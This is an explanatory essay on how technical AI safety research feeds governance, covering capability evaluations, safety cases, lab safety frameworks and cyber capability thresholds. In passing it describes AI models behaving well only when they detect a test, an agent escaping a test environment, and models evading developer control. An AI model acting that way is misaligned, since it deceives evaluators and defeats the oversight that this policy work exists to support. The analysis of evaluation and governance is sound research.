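# Technical Safety Research as an Input to AI Governance: Evaluations, Safety Cases and Standards

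## What does it mean for safety research to work through governance?

Technical AI safety research studies how AI systems could cause harm and how engineers might prevent it. Its results can be used in two ways. First, a company that trains AI models may adopt a method directly. For example, it might train its next model with a published technique that makes models harder to trick into giving dangerous answers. Second, the research may produce a tool that people outside the company use to require, check or stop something. For example, a government institute might run a test before a model's release, lawmakers might refer to a written specification in a law, or an auditor might compare a company's claims with what its computers did.

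The same piece of work can often take either route, direct adoption by a lab or governance. A test of whether a model can coach a beginner through making a pathogen could go into a lab's own release checklist or into a government's. Direct adoption depends on the lab wanting to use the test. The governance route exists for cases in which a frontier lab, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, would not have used it voluntarily.

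Much of this work is called technical AI governance, which *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) defines as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI". Governance here means the processes and structures through which people make, implement and enforce decisions about AI, so it includes norms and institutions as well as statutes. The paper lists three functions. Technical work can identify where governance needs to step in, for example by tracking progress in video generation to predict the risk of deepfakes. It can inform a choice between policies, since whether registration or disclosure works better may depend on technical details. It can also enhance the options by supplying a mechanism for enforcement or compliance. For example, a robust way to evaluate a model with "black-box" access, where the tester can send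 queries and read answers but cannot look inside, could help outside auditors work more thoroughly.

Reuel and colleagues leave out work that directly makes AI systems safer, except where it supports governance. That boundary is hard to apply in practice. For example, a method for catching a model that deceives its overseers both makes the model safer to run and produces evidence that a regulator could demand. Reuel and colleagues call many of the tools in their catalogue hypothetical and speculative, and they say that solving every problem on their list would not solve AI governance.

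Policymakers can also back a technique before anyone knows whether it works. Bucknall (2025), in *An Overview of Technical AI Governance*, recalls policymakers' enthusiasm for watermarking, which hides a machine-readable mark in AI-generated content, at a time when nobody knew whether such marks could survive a determined attempt to remove them. Anyone can try to remove the mark from a text by rewording it. Bucknall describes a progression from aims and principles through regulation to standards, with more technical detail needed at each stage. Technical work also needs input from policymakers. Engineers can offer several methods of counting the computing power used to develop a model, but policymakers have to say whether they want a rule to cover a handful of models or many.

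### Product safety and catastrophic risk

Product safety is the safety a company provides because failures would lose it customers, expose it to liability or damage its reputation. Suppose an airline uses a model for customer service and the model invents a refund policy. The airline loses money, complains, perhaps sues, and may buy from a competitor next year, so the model's developer has a strong reason to fix the fault. In corporate disclosures quoted in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), companies warn of "reputational harm and increased liability exposure" from AI, and of privacy and security worries that could drive customers away.

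Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large harm that falls mostly on people outside the sale. The standard example is a model that walks an untrained person through making a pathogen. The buyer gets what they paid for, and the victims never dealt with the company. According to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the costs of the catastrophic risks that companies create "are not priced into their release and scaling decisions".

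Lawmakers have put numbers on the idea. The State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a law on large AI developers, covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must be one of three kinds:

- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
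- without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

The legal definition depends on the size and cause of the harm, regardless of whether the victims were customers. In a disaster that large, most victims would probably not be customers.

Product safety and protection against catastrophe overlap a good deal. A lab whose chatbot gives out bomb recipes gets terrible publicity, so it has a commercial reason to refuse obvious misuse, which also removes some catastrophic risk. Guarding a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, also serves both purposes, because the weights are among the lab's most valuable property and a thief could strip out the safeguards.

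The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Customers cannot tell whether a model behaves well only when it detects a test, and a powerful model that a lab uses only internally, for its own research, has no customers. California's SB 53 addresses internal use separately by requiring large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments they make of the catastrophic risk it poses.

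### Four instruments and the bodies that use them

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, especially anything dangerous. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes methods ranging from automatically graded question sets to studies that compare people using a model with people using only ordinary tools such as internet search. An evaluator can also set in advance a threshold, the level of capability at which specified duties begin.

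A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators in the nuclear and rail industries have long written them for their regulators. The developer has to show that the system is safe, so a regulator who finds a flaw in the argument can reject it without proving that the system is dangerous.

A technical standard is an agreed written specification of how to measure, build or manage something. Legislators can refer to a standard instead of writing the technical details into the statute. NIST, the US standards agency, is taking comments until February 22, 2027 on draft guidance called *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the agency's current term for advanced AI, and uplift is the extra ability a person gains from a model's help.

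Verification tools let outsiders independently check a company's statements. The verification problems Reuel and colleagues list include confirming what data went into a model, where its chips are, and what computation those chips are running.

Five organisations do much of the work of building, running or enforcing these instruments.

- AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, is a part of the Cabinet Office that tests frontier models and has no regulatory powers.
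- CAISSI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre (CAISI until autumn 2026), relies on voluntary agreements with developers, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.
- The AI Office is the European Commission body that enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.
- METR is an American nonprofit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own.
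- Apollo Research is an auditor, a public benefit corporation since 2026, that tests models for deception and for the covert pursuit of goals their developers did not intend.

Government bodies are not necessarily independent. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) described CAISI staff as reporting informally to a White House office.

### The chain from a finding to a changed decision

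A theory of impact is the chain of steps by which a piece of work is expected to change the outcome that matters. For research that works through governance, the chain has four steps.

1. *A valid measurement.* The result reflects the thing people care about, such as how much a model would really help a novice.
2. *Adoption.* An official body or an auditor takes up the instrument and uses it.
3. *Power to act.* Someone who holds the result can do something with it: delay a release, attach conditions, impose a fine.
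4. *A changed decision.* A lab trains, deploys or secures a model differently from the counterfactual, meaning what it would have done without the research.

Take a research group that has designed a new test for help with pathogens. The figures below are invented, purely as an illustration.

| Link | Chance, if the links above it hold | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Valid measurement | 0.5 | 0.5 |
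| Adoption | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Power to act | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Changed decision | 0.3 | 0.03 |

The product is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.03, or 3%. That may still justify the work if the decision is important enough, and the chance is higher for a test that several agencies could adopt.

Each figure is conditional on the earlier links holding. For example, the 0.5 for power is the chance that a body can act given that it has adopted a valid test. The chance might be lower for an agency picked at random, because a government worried enough to adopt the test is probably also more likely to have given its agency some powers. When the links tend to hold or fail together, estimating the four chances without conditioning on the earlier links and then multiplying them gives the wrong answer.

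The total cannot exceed the smallest probability in the chain. The chance that the lab would change course is 0.3, so the total could not rise above 0.3 even if every earlier step were certain. A perfect test would raise validity from 0.5 to 1 but only double the total to 0.06, whereas certainty that the lab would change course would raise it to 0.10. This is awkward for researchers, who have most control over the measurement and least over what a lab does with it.

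Whether a finding concerns product safety matters at that last link. Suppose an evaluation finds that a coding agent sometimes deletes its users' files, an agency with real powers takes up the finding, and the lab repairs the fault within a week. Every earlier link held, but angry customers would have forced the same repair, perhaps a few days later, so the research changed almost nothing. With a finding about pathogens, no customer is complaining, so if the lab acts, governance probably deserves some of the credit. But the lab also has less reason of its own to act. The decisions most worth changing are likely to be the ones that labs resist changing, so more depends on whether anybody can compel them to.

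A failed step can do harm, which the arithmetic leaves out. If an agency adopts an invalid test, a dangerous model may pass it, and everyone then becomes less cautious.

### Apollo's version, and a British one

Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) set out much of this reasoning early. It distinguished five kinds of audit, covering AI systems themselves, the design of training runs, deployment plans, security, and the institutions that develop and regulate AI. Evaluations of AI systems were supposed to help in several ways. They could catch a dangerous model before release. They could let researchers see an alignment technique fail and try again, when the first failure might otherwise come in the real world. And they could produce evidence striking enough to persuade policymakers to regulate.

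Apollo set out the conditions for this to work, and they are close to the four links. On validity, it conceded that existing methods could at best prove the presence of a dangerous capability, never its absence, and that labs might end up training models to pass the tests. On adoption, it assumed that regulations would come to require external audits, and warned of a race to the bottom if labs could choose their own auditors. On power, it noted that auditors could make only "non-binding recommendations", and said that audits had little point if a bad result had no consequences.

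Apollo said less about the counterfactual, and described two opposing effects. A lab that expects an audit may take more care from the start, so auditors have some effect without ever blocking anything. But a lab may instead do less safety work of its own because it counts on the auditors to find the problems, and may later cite them to shield itself from liability. Apollo expected the benefits to outweigh the harms, though in 2023 it was judging institutions that mostly did not exist yet.

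Apollo Research's later work focuses more on government. *An Overview of Our Current Governance Efforts* describes papers on connecting the results of dangerous-capability tests to wider governance mechanisms, along with briefings for the AI Office, the American and British institutes and congressional staff. Apollo says this work has informed legislative frameworks on both sides of the Atlantic. This claim of adoption is fairly loose, since the overview names no clause that the work changed.

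The British government had a similar sequence in mind when it founded AISI. In its *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the first step was to understand the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, which would "then inform our regulatory framework". In de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), sent at the end of November, AISI's directors warned that they believed AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them, though they were "highly uncertain". They added that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported.

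Burnham took it up at once. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) announced a cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham, and said that AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and responsible and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation of their models, but the announcement did not oblige them to accept it.

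## Why might this research matter, or backfire, when labs stop at product safety?

Burnham left labs free to refuse outside testing. Supporters of the governance route expect labs with that freedom to do too little about catastrophic risk, even when their leaders mean well. Some critics go further and think safety research can make matters worse if nobody can compel labs to use it. Both views depend on how labs behave, and by late 2026 there is a fair amount of evidence about that.

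### The incentive argument

A lab mostly does not pay for the harm its products cause to third parties. For example, using invented figures, a safety measure might cost a lab $50 million, save it $10 million in lawsuits and lost customers, and spare third parties $500 million of expected harm. The measure is worth about ten times what it costs, but a lab that counts only its own money loses $40 million by adopting it. If the measure saved the lab $60 million instead, the lab would adopt it without any regulator. Governance can therefore improve things only where a measure costs the lab more than it saves the lab, but less than its total benefit to everyone, including the lab.

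Some lab leaders care about outsiders and might accept losing the $40 million. Competition makes this harder, because a lab that delays a model can lose customers, investors and staff to a rival that does not, and the rival's model may cause the harm anyway. Anthropic has warned that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no AI company can slow down alone without regulation, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

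If that is right, safety research that takes up a lab's time is optional unless somebody can require it. Researchers can publish a better test, but each lab decides whether to spend three weeks running it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that regulation shapes market incentives by rewarding some uses of a technology and punishing others, and that a few unencumbered companies racing for market share is "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". A rule that covers every lab also removes much of the competitive disadvantage of running the test, since rivals have to spend the three weeks too. The rule may not apply to labs in other countries.

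The argument does not apply to product safety, and the essay *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* points out that much AI safety work is ordinary product safety engineering.

### What labs promise

Safety frameworks, in which companies say which dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them, are good evidence of how far labs will commit themselves. In connection with a 2024 summit in Seoul, eighteen companies promised to publish one. Twelve have done so, and six have broken the promise. The frameworks therefore show what companies write when governments request them but do not require them, which is probably a little more than they would write if nobody asked.

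In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve frameworks. They took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and grouped them into four equally weighted dimensions. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% on one it met to the highest possible standard. Commitments worded as "we may consider" scored lower than those worded as "we will". Two researchers did the first scoring and two more checked it for consistency.

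| Dimension | Median company | Highest company | Best of all companies combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governing risk decisions | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

For the last column, Stelling and colleagues added up the highest score that any company achieved on each criterion. A company at the median could triple its overall score by copying its competitors, without any new research. The gap is widest in governance, where other industries have decades of practice to borrow from. Only one company, G42 of Abu Dhabi, clearly had a management committee for these risks, and eight of the twelve scored zero for having an executive risk officer. Appointing a risk officer is cheap and well understood,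 so a lack of technical knowledge cannot explain those scores. It might partly explain the scores in risk analysis, where even the combined best practice reaches only 39%.

Some of the gaps matter directly to outsiders. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and none committed to letting external evaluators write their reports without interference. But ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% on setting out how they decide whether to go ahead with a model.

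These scores are for documents, and a lab may do more or less than it writes down. xAI's framework had led people to expect a model card, a published account of a model and its test results, but xAI released Grok 4 without one. The draft framework had also set specific capability thresholds, which the final version left out, and Grok 4's cyber abilities exceed the thresholds in the draft. The ranking also depends on the method. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas AI Lab Watch, which looks at more than frameworks, gave them 5% and 20%. SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The comparison between the median and the best existing practice is more reliable than any company's absolute score, because it does not assume that a young industry should already look like nuclear power.

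California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to make those promises vague.

### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

The Anthropic framework that ranked first was the May 2025 version, which the company has since replaced. The original Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, defined capability levels and the protections each would require. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* from GovAI, a research organisation. Version 3.0, released on February 24, 2026, removed that commitment. GovAI reports that Anthropic's main justification was a collective action problem, because the level of catastrophic risk depends on what all frontier developers do.

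Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which summarises the interview, the new policy commits the company to matching or surpassing its competitors' safety efforts and to delaying development only under certain conditions. Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the old policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

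The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* gives a less flattering explanation, that frontier companies weaken their safety commitments as profit incentives grow. It adds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all lack a robust commitment not to release AIs they judge to be highly dangerous. Either explanation supports the incentive argument, since a company that can withdraw a promise will tend to keep it only while it can afford to.

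The two explanations do predict different behaviour towards regulation. A company that dropped its pledge because of its rivals should welcome rules that bind everyone, and a company that dropped it for profit should resist them. So far Anthropic's public position fits the first. In June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that governments should block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation with five elements:

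- risk assessments;
- testing and auditing;
- outside evaluators embedded in the labs;
- speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement;
- measures to pace the frontier as a whole.

Amodei also warned that big tech should not be trusted to regulate itself, as Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. But a company gives up very little by supporting legislation in general. A better test would be whether Anthropic supports a particular bill that would delay one of its own models. Karpf is also wary, because Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it down.

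### OpenAI asks for shared limits

OpenAI reached a similar conclusion nine months after Anthropic changed its policy. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argued for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They wrote that these limits should loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and that developers should have to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

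In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI wants shared rules so that cautious labs do not fall behind. It suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and basing the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do. The post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obey it, or what would happen to labs that did not.

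Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is about right as a description of what the proposal obliges OpenAI to do today. It lacks a measure that people trust, a first threshold, and a way to judge whether the safeguards are good enough, which is roughly what technical governance research is supposed to supply. Even a government that wanted to impose OpenAI's two principles next month would need all three first.

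### Evidence that labs do more than customers demand

Labs do take some steps that no buyer asked for. They let AISI and CAISI test their models under voluntary arrangements. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, whatever its competitors did, and by November the company had begun working with some evaluators. Also in September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a test environment. OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

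Amodei's general explanation is a "Race to the Top". Other companies can adopt safety techniques once someone has published them, and responsible practices attract good staff, which pushes rivals to match them. Amodei asks recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies then almost always become much more interested in it. Amodei has an interest in this account, but it can be checked against the companies' frameworks. Two years after the first Responsible Scaling Policy, many other companies had published frameworks of their own, with a push from governments in Seoul, but much of the content had not spread. Most of the other companies, for example, had nothing comparable to the policy's commitment to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer.

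Cost estimates seem at first to undermine the incentive argument. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* paraphrases an estimate by the blogger Scott Alexander that safety regulation would add at most 1–2% to the cost of training. It also gives figures of about $25 million for internal testing and $25 billion for training runs. That is only 0.1%, so the 1–2% must either include other costs or be a mistake. Either way, if safety is so cheap, labs might as well provide it voluntarily.

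The essay replies that direct costs are a poor guide to how much evaluations slow a lab down. Roughly 2,000 of Facebook's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, work in its legal department, but they slow the company down by much more than 2.5%. Coordinating with evaluators also slows a lab down, which matters a great deal if AI is helping to build the next generation of AI.

Acting on a bad test result could also cost a lab much more than running the test. The test may cost $25 million, but holding back a finished model for three months could lose the lab far more than that in revenue, and weaken its position as well. This would explain why labs accept testing fairly readily but are much more reluctant to promise a pause. In Amodei's plan, Anthropic likewise committed to embedded evaluators by itself, but limits on the pace of progress were to wait for coordination among companies and then among governments.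 The incentive argument is therefore strongest for research whose results would cause a long delay, and weak for research that would only require a lab to run another test.

### Could research help the reckless labs?

Some advocates of AI policy have turned the incentive argument against safety research itself. Their reasoning has four premises:

1. Labs with more capable AI improve it faster, because they attract more investment and can use their own models for research.
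2. Cautious labs, which hold themselves to higher safety standards, develop capabilities more slowly than reckless labs.
3. Reckless labs are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
4. Without strong advocacy and policy work, cautious labs will adopt more of what safety researchers recommend than reckless labs will.

Each new safeguard then slows the cautious labs, so the reckless ones pull ahead, and being ahead helps them widen their lead. The leading lab ends up more reckless than if the researchers had found nothing. On this view, strong safety research with weak governance is the worst combination, and funders should move money into advocacy, even if it has to come from research budgets.

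Anyone can test the premise that a lead helps a lab get further ahead by measuring how long rivals take to match each new best model. A lengthening gap would support the premise. One reader of the essay on China doubts that the gap has to lengthen, because even a lab that is vastly ahead in capability may be only a few months ahead in time, and a rival that starts improving itself later may improve faster.

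The claim that caution is slow is probably the weakest. If safety procedures took up 2% of a lab's time, the lab would be about a week behind after a year. At 20% it would be ten weeks behind, which could be decisive. Anthropic doesn't fit the claim well, since it had the highest-scoring framework and Karpf still described it in September 2026 as winning the race. Perhaps caution attracts talent, as Amodei believes, or perhaps Anthropic stayed ahead partly because in February it had given up the commitment most likely to slow it down. Caution can certainly hurt a lab in other ways. The US government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk during a dispute with the Department of War, and the Center for AI Safety noted that no other AI company had faced an equivalent sanction. The labs could largely settle whether caution is slow by publishing how many days each safety procedure adds between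 the end of training and release.

It is almost true by definition that reckless labs are more dangerous. The claim becomes empirical only if someone measures recklessness separately from danger, for example by framework scores, and compares the scores with each lab's record of incidents.

Amodei's Race to the Top conflicts with the argument most directly on uneven adoption. Both could be right, but about different research. A technique that makes a model more reliable will spread to every lab, including the reckless ones, because customers like it, but a test that might delay a release by three months will not. One could check this by taking a list of published safety methods, estimating how much time each takes, and seeing which labs were using it two years after publication.

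The best reply to the whole argument is that the rules it calls for need technical content. Legislators who want every lab to test whether its models help with pathogens need a test that works. The argument is therefore much weaker against tools for regulators than against methods that only a willing lab would use. Even so, a test may exist for years before any law requires it, and during those years only the cautious labs take on the burden of running it.

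### Problems that decision-makers can see

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can see and understand it, and illegible otherwise. Leaders and policymakers are unlikely to deploy a model, or allow others to deploy it, while a legible problem looks unsolved, but an illegible problem does not delay deployment. Solving a legible problem may therefore bring forward the release of a model that still has illegible ones.

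Suppose a regulator is holding back a model because it gives usable advice on pathogens. The model also behaves well only when it detects a test, but only a few researchers suspect this. If safety researchers solve the pathogen problem in March instead of December, the model is released nine months earlier, and those who suspect the second problem have nine fewer months to try to convince others before the release.

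Some people distrust any argument that we should not improve something because others will respond badly. They say improvements usually do good. This instinct is reasonable, but it is a weak rebuttal, because a familiar case against making AI more capable also depends on others responding badly, by deploying it too early. A better reply is that visible problems may not delay deployment, because people can overlook obvious problems when enough money is at stake.

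If the incentive argument is right, labs will not wait for solutions to catastrophic problems unless somebody makes them. Dai's argument depends on labs waiting, at least when the problem is obvious, so the two arguments cannot both be fully right about the same lab and problem. If a lab would have released the model anyway, solving the visible problem makes the release safer but no earlier. Dai's worry applies best to problems that customers also care about, and to labs under a regulator who can hold a model back. This is a difficulty for the governance route, because effective regulation would strengthen the side effect that Dai describes.

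The objection does not apply to governance research that makes hidden problems visible. An evaluation that shows a minister a model behaving differently when given signs that nobody is watching makes an illegible problem legible, and gives the regulator a reason to wait. Dai's distinction is therefore more useful for deciding which research to do than whether to do any. The historical premise can also be checked by finding out, for each delayed release, which problem caused the delay and whether the model came out soon after somebody solved it.

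### Tests that reassure too much

Critics use the word *safetywashing*, by analogy with greenwashing, for work that makes a company look safer than it is. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their method could miss this, because it checks whether a framework contains a commitment but not whether the commitment is any good. A company could score well for defining capability thresholds even if it set them too high to catch a dangerous model in time, or for promising third-party audits even if it then chose auditors who lack expertise or independence. Stelling and colleagues add that public scoring may encourage companies to make strong commitments for the sake of reputation.

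An honest test can also backfire if people relax too much when a model passes. Suppose that 20 out of every 100 new models are dangerous enough to cause a disaster. Without a test, everyone is wary, and precautions such as limited release prevent half of the disasters, leaving 10. If a test catches 60% of the dangerous models and everyone drops the precautions for any model that passes, 8 dangerous models get through and cause 8 disasters, slightly fewer than without the test. If the test catches only 40%, 12 get through and cause 12 disasters, more than without the test. In this simple example, a test does net harm if the share of dangerous models it catches is smaller than the share of disasters the abandoned precautions would have prevented. If people keep their precautions, even the weaker test reduces the number of disasters from 10 to 6.

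The effect of a test therefore depends largely on what people would have done without it. A lab that stops at product safety may be taking few precautions against catastrophe, so it has little to abandon, and a test that catches even a tenth of the dangerous models would help. False reassurance is more dangerous when someone would otherwise have acted. For example, ministers might drop a bill because labs have passed weak voluntary tests, when the bill might have worked better.

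Researchers could cheaply study how much a passed evaluation makes people relax. They could give officials the same description of a model, with and without a passed evaluation, and ask how dangerous the model seems and what restrictions they would impose. Comparing the answers with the share of dangerous models that the test catches would show whether officials were reading too much into a pass. The effect on labs is harder to measure from outside. Apollo worried in 2023 that labs would do less safety work of their own once they could rely on auditors. Anthropic's embedded evaluators may be able to see whether that happens, because they have employee-like access.

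## How does a capability test become a threshold that triggers duties?

To turn a capability test into a threshold, people first name a harm, describe how it could come about, and identify where a model would help. They then build a task to stand in for that help, draw out the model's full ability, and score it. Finally, they decide which result matters and what a developer must do when a model reaches it. Until then, a test result has no consequences. These steps are easiest to follow for cyberattacks, because AISI publishes its measurements and OpenAI publishes its thresholds.

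### From a harm to a task

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's safety framework for the most severe harms. OpenAI tracks a capability closely if it meets five conditions:

- there is a plausible route from the capability to the harm;
- tests can measure abilities that closely track the harm;
- the harm is severe, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage;
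- people could not already cause it with older tools, such as those available in 2021;
- the harm is immediate, or nobody could put it right afterwards.

Because of the measurement condition, OpenAI may leave out a danger that is hard to test. For example, it has no threshold for help with nuclear weapons, partly because nobody can fully study the subject without classified information.

Cyberattack meets all five conditions. Bottlenecks such as the time and skill an attack takes limit how many attacks criminals can carry out. OpenAI is concerned that a model could remove those bottlenecks, so that attacks become far more numerous and defenders cannot keep up. The test should therefore measure how much of a skilled attacker's work a model can do by itself.

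Testers cannot test a model's hacking ability on a real company's network, so they build substitutes. AISI uses narrow tasks, which are self-contained puzzles where the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a practice system, and cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where it has to complete a long series of steps in order. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

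The narrow tasks and the ranges both leave out parts of a real attack. The narrow tasks cover only some of the relevant skills, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and the early ranges were small, undefended networks that the attacker had already entered. A model that completes these tests might still fail against a company with a competent security team.

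### Scoring models by the length of task

AISI summarises performance on the narrow tasks as a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability. It measures a task's length by the time a human expert would need. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relies on experts' estimates for the rest. It then runs each model on the tasks, works out how the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, that length was 16 minutes.

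In November 2025 AISI estimated that the best models' horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Leaving out any single model moves the newer estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and METR's results for software tasks imply a similar 4.2 months. The next two leading models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did substantially better than the February trend predicted.

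The measurements are weakest for the most capable models. Only six tasks in the suite take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, so the suite cannot distinguish a model whose limit is 15 hours from one whose limit is 50.

AISI has built harder ranges as models improved, but these also become outdated quickly. Its hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, but both newer models solved it in every completed run. Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reported that AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer".

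### Drawing out a model's full ability

Testers who want to know what an attacker could do with a model have to try as hard as the attacker would. OpenAI therefore tests a version that almost never refuses a request, on the highest settings and with the best available scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and manage a long job). AISI switched off the cyber safeguards for its Zero Energy runs, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could get from the public product. OpenAI still treats a one-time result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release.

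The computing budget makes a particularly large difference. Testers usually limit how many tokens, or pieces of text, a model may read and write per attempt. AISI's time horizons allow 2.5 million tokens per task, which keeps results comparable from year to year. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, shows how much this limit can lead testers to underestimate models. When AISI raised the budget to 50 million tokens, the best models' estimated horizon rose from about 2 hours to about 14. No model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens.

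A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, because longer tasks need more tokens, and those tasks matter most for a danger threshold. An AI agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week's work. On AISI's first two cyber ranges, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. AISI noted that this took no particular technical skill, so an attacker could do the same without expertise.

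The effect of larger token budgets varies a lot between subjects. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on five sets of problems in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge, and added AISI's existing cyber data. They raised the token limits, let models summarise their earlier work when they ran out of room, and let them submit repeated answers. Scores were about 12 percentage points higher than with typical published budgets on a set of very hard mathematics problems and on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, but only 0.3 points higher on a medical test and one of the software tests. The mathematics figure comes from 12 problems, and the gain varied widely. On the narrow cyber tasks, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens.

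Some of the gain comes from feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, extra tokens added 15.5 points when the model learned whether each answer was correct, and 8.3 when it did not. Models in the cyber tests learned when they had completed a task, which seems reasonable because a real attacker can often see whether an attack has worked.

A capability threshold is meaningless unless it specifies a token budget for the test. If a regulator attached a duty to an eight-hour time horizon, the best models in AISI's July study would fall well below the threshold with 2.5 million tokens and well above it with 50 million. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security firm Irregular from March 2026, gives a similar example, in which a larger budget raises a model's success rate from 5% to 30% and takes it past a threshold.

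The token budget also affects how fast models seem to improve, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released in the year before the July study, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the horizon seemed to double every four months at the lower budget, it would double every two and a half months at the higher one, and officials who planned around the lower budget would have less time than they thought.

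The right token budget for a test depends on the attacker in the threat model. In the March study, an attempt at AISI's limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, which almost any criminal could afford. A hostile government could spend far more. AISI now tests models at several budgets and is trying to find the point where a larger budget no longer lets them complete harder tasks.

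### What a clean result proves

A model that fails every attempt, even with a generous budget, may still be able to do the task. Suppose it fails 50 independent attempts. If its chance of success on each attempt is p, the chance of 50 failures is (1 − p)^50. Setting this equal to 5% gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or about 5.8%, which is the 95% upper bound on the success rate. If the true rate were higher, 50 straight failures would happen less than 5% of the time.

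An attacker may be able to try repeatedly. At a success rate of 5.8% per attempt, the chance of failing 100 times in a row is (1 − 0.058)^100, or about 0.25%, so the attacker would have about a 99.75% chance of succeeding at least once. A model that never succeeded in testing could therefore still be almost certain to succeed at least once in 100 attempts.

| Attempts, all failures | Upper bound on success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 tries at that rate |
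|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | almost 100% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 99.75% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
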